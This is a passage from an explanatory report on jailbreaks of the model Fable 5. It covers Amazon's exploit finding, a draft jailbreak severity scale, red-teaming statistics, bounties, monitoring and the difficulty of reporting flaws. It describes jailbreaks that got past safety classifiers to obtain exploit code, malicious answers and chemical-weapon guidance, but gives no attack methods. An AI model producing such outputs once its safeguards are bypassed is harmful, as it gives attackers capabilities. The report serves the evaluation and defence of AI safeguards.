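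Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, made a similar argument. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), she described what Amazon's researchers had obtained as essentially ordinary code repair, which they turned into test scripts through several manual steps. Programming assistants that couldn't fix security flaws would be of little use to the people defending software.

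Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to refuse many requests that are probably harmless, which creates a safety margin around the dangerous ones. An attack can therefore get past a classifier without reaching anything harmful. Anthropic thought this was true of every jailbreak reported by 30 June.

The exploit demonstration fits that account less well. In July, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block, which put exploit development in the "high-risk dual use" category, outside the low-risk work that overlaps with the safety margin. By that list, Amazon's researchers seem to have obtained one output that the safeguards were supposed to stop, even if any other model would have produced it.

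Anthropic's June statement is also hard to reconcile with Davies's post. Anthropic said that all the potential jailbreaks disclosed to it were either entirely benign or minor, while Davies described malicious answers and actions. The institute might not have disclosed its results in full, or Anthropic might have graded them as minor, but outsiders can't tell which.

On the public evidence, the second interpretation explains Amazon's finding better. More hours of testing before release might have found the same weakness, but Anthropic would probably have judged it harmless and released the model anyway. If a list like the one from July, with examples of tolerable failures, had been published before launch, the government could have checked the finding against it. The first interpretation still applies to the institute's jailbreak, which deserved more time regardless of Amazon's finding.

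### Grading how serious a jailbreak is

The episode led Anthropic to start drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. SecurityBrief UK reported on the first draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, on 3 July. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes:

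| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | The method works on a single vulnerability | It works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | The method works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the method takes months of specialist work | Anyone can find it online |

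The scores on the four axes add up to a provisional level. Reviewers may raise this level, for example if the developer has no quick fix or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. So if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, Amazon's finding would be CJS-0, no matter how easy the method was to repeat.

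Anthropic drafted this rule just after a dispute in which the rule would have helped the company, so it deserves careful scrutiny. The rule makes sense for measuring the harm that one jailbreak adds, since an attacker who can get the same help elsewhere gains nothing from that jailbreak. But it also means that one company's poorly protected model can lower the severity scores of every other company's jailbreaks. If several models became equally dangerous and equally easy to break, each jailbreak could score zero while the total danger grew.

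A jailbreak's score can also change without any change to the model. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a well-known flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, such a jailbreak would have been serious. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would be CJS-0. Publishing a secret method raises the overall score, because the discoverability score goes from nothing to the maximum.

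Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's draft with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have used for two decades to rate flaws in ordinary software. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades them on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match three of the four axes in Anthropic's draft. Because the Forum's members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, its proposal has a better chance of becoming a common standard than one company's draft.

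### Stopping when some failures are minor

Before release, a developer can require that testing find no failures of any kind, or no severe ones. In a hypothetical example, 60 independent red-teaming campaigns produce 12 minor jailbreaks, each from a different campaign, and no severe ones. If each campaign has a 20% chance of finding something, and the developer requires ten clean campaigns in a row, any given run of ten has an 11% chance of passing. Anthropic warned in June that treating every narrow jailbreak as grounds for a recall would halt new releases across the industry.

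If only severe jailbreaks count, all 60 campaigns are clean, and the zero-failure bound says that probably fewer than 4.9% of such campaigns would find one. Whether that is low enough depends on how bad a severe jailbreak would be. Suppose that each level of the scale is five times as serious as the last, and that the developer tolerates one-fifth as many findings at each step:

| Findings at this level or worse | Share of campaigns the developer tolerates | Clean campaigns needed for 95% confidence |
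|---|---|---|
| CJS-1 | 25% | 11 |
| CJS-2 | 5% | 59 |
| CJS-3 | 1% | 299 |
| CJS-4 | 0.2% | 1,497 |

One campaign can count as evidence for the claim in every row, and a minor finding invalidates only the first claim. The claim that nobody will find a critical jailbreak sounds the most modest but needs by far the most evidence, and no developer will run the 1,497 expert campaigns it requires. A developer could run far fewer if it had tested its teams on positive controls with critical weaknesses and knew how often the teams found them.

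Minor jailbreaks are also evidence about how common severe ones are. In the example, none of the 12 jailbreaks was severe, but with so small a sample, as many as 22% of all such jailbreaks could be. If the public later found 100 more of the same general kind, the developer should be prepared for up to about 22 of them to be severe.

A minor jailbreak can become a severe one with more work, as the institute's nearly did in two days. A sensible rule would let a developer stop testing with minor jailbreaks unfixed only after a new team has tried to extend each one and failed. Someone outside the company should also check the severity grades, because a developer could otherwise get a clean result by reclassifying its only severe finding as minor without fixing it.

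### Bounties, monitoring and repairs

After release, a developer can pay or invite outsiders to keep looking for jailbreaks. Anthropic has opened a programme on HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws, where anyone can submit hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5. It has also promised that a team will monitor its main reporting channels at all hours. The company says it will start adding temporary protections as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is among the most severe, such as one that criminals are using against a power grid.

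Monitoring can reveal attackers who would never report what they found. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days so that its staff can investigate jailbreaks, a policy it admits has hurt it with customers. If someone uses a jailbreak for 90 days before anyone notices, Anthropic can examine only the last 30 days of that activity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, also lists monitoring as one of the company's protections, alongside blocking safeguards.

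Monitoring and repairs have to be fast enough for the threat. Anthropic's repair and the government's review took 18 days, less than the month that Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer allows itself, but Fable 5 was switched off throughout. Someone hacking with an AI agent might need only a day, so an 18-day repair could be too slow if the company left its model running.

A repair also needs its own test. Anthropic's figure of more than 99% applies to the technique Amazon reported, so it doesn't measure how well the new classifier stops variations on that technique. After a repair, a developer should test the protections both separately and together. The Frontier Model Forum explains that separate tests make weak parts easier to identify, while combined tests can expose problems that appear only when the protections interact.

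Jailbreaks often work on more than one company's models, so developers also benefit from learning about jailbreaks of each other's models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that the Forum's member companies have shared vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks with each other.

### When to test again

Some companies set a calendar for reviewing their safeguards. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes a developer's policy of reapproving them at least once a year. An annual review is useful as a last resort, but Fable 5 needed a new classifier within three weeks of its release. Retesting should mostly follow events:

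| Event | Why the old result may no longer apply | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak works on another company's model | Attackers will soon try it on this one | Test it and close variations within days |
| The developer loosens a classifier | Testers attacked a stricter system | Repeat known attacks, then bring in experts |
| The model gains new tools | A jailbreak that produced bad answers may now produce bad actions | Attack the model on long tasks |
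| Monitoring finds an unexplained pattern | Someone may have a working method | Have experts investigate |
| A minor jailbreak becomes public | Many more people can build on it | Grade it again and try to extend it |

Developers may be most tempted to skip retesting after they loosen a classifier, because customers want fewer refusals and the change looks like a minor improvement. Anthropic has said it will keep refining Fable 5's new classifier to reduce false alarms, and each change could reopen a gap that the June repair closed.

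Independent benchmarks can help developers decide when to bring experts back. Gray Swan runs private tests on each new release, using attacks from its public competitions, and has compared 54 models on resistance to chemical and biological misuse. Such tests are cheap, and if a new version does much worse than the last, they give the developer an early reason to send it back to the experts.

### Complaints from outside researchers

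A developer can fix only the jailbreaks it hears about. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that most AI companies make reporting needlessly difficult. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

Google has said that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that they could report a single bad answer but not describe a method of attack. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. The only response was an automated reply.

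OpenAI and Anthropic offer bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks, but researchers must apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept a grade based on criteria they can't see. Under Anthropic's terms, they need the company's consent to discuss even jailbreaks it has fixed. The agreements also don't make clear whether a researcher whose jailbreak works on several companies' models may warn the other companies.

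It makes sense to keep a jailbreak secret until the developer has fixed it, but not permanently. Anthropic's jailbreak programme shows that a company can be more open. It requires no non-disclosure agreement, lets researchers publish once they have agreed on timing, and allows them to tell other affected companies. But it pays nothing, so it may attract fewer of the best attackers.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave aren't neutral, since both have been frustrated by these channels and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. But the incentives they describe are real. A company that advertises how well its model resisted red-teaming has a reason to grade a new jailbreak as minor. It may also prefer not to acknowledge a report that could help someone sue it.

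Poor reporting channels weaken a developer's safety claims as well as its repairs. If a developer receives no reports of severe jailbreaks in a year, the rule of three suggests that the expected number found was no more than about three, assuming that everyone who finds one reports it. If only one in four would report it, the limit rises to about 12. The developer therefore can't treat a lack of reports as evidence that severe jailbreaks are rare unless it knows that people are willing and able to report them.

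Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish their grading criteria, accept reports all year and let researchers describe their work in general terms once the problem is fixed. For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade jailbreaks, notify every affected company and publish how long companies took to fix them. Software security has had a similar body, CERT/CC, since 1988. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into CERT/CC's existing process, though AI companies can still choose whether to respond.
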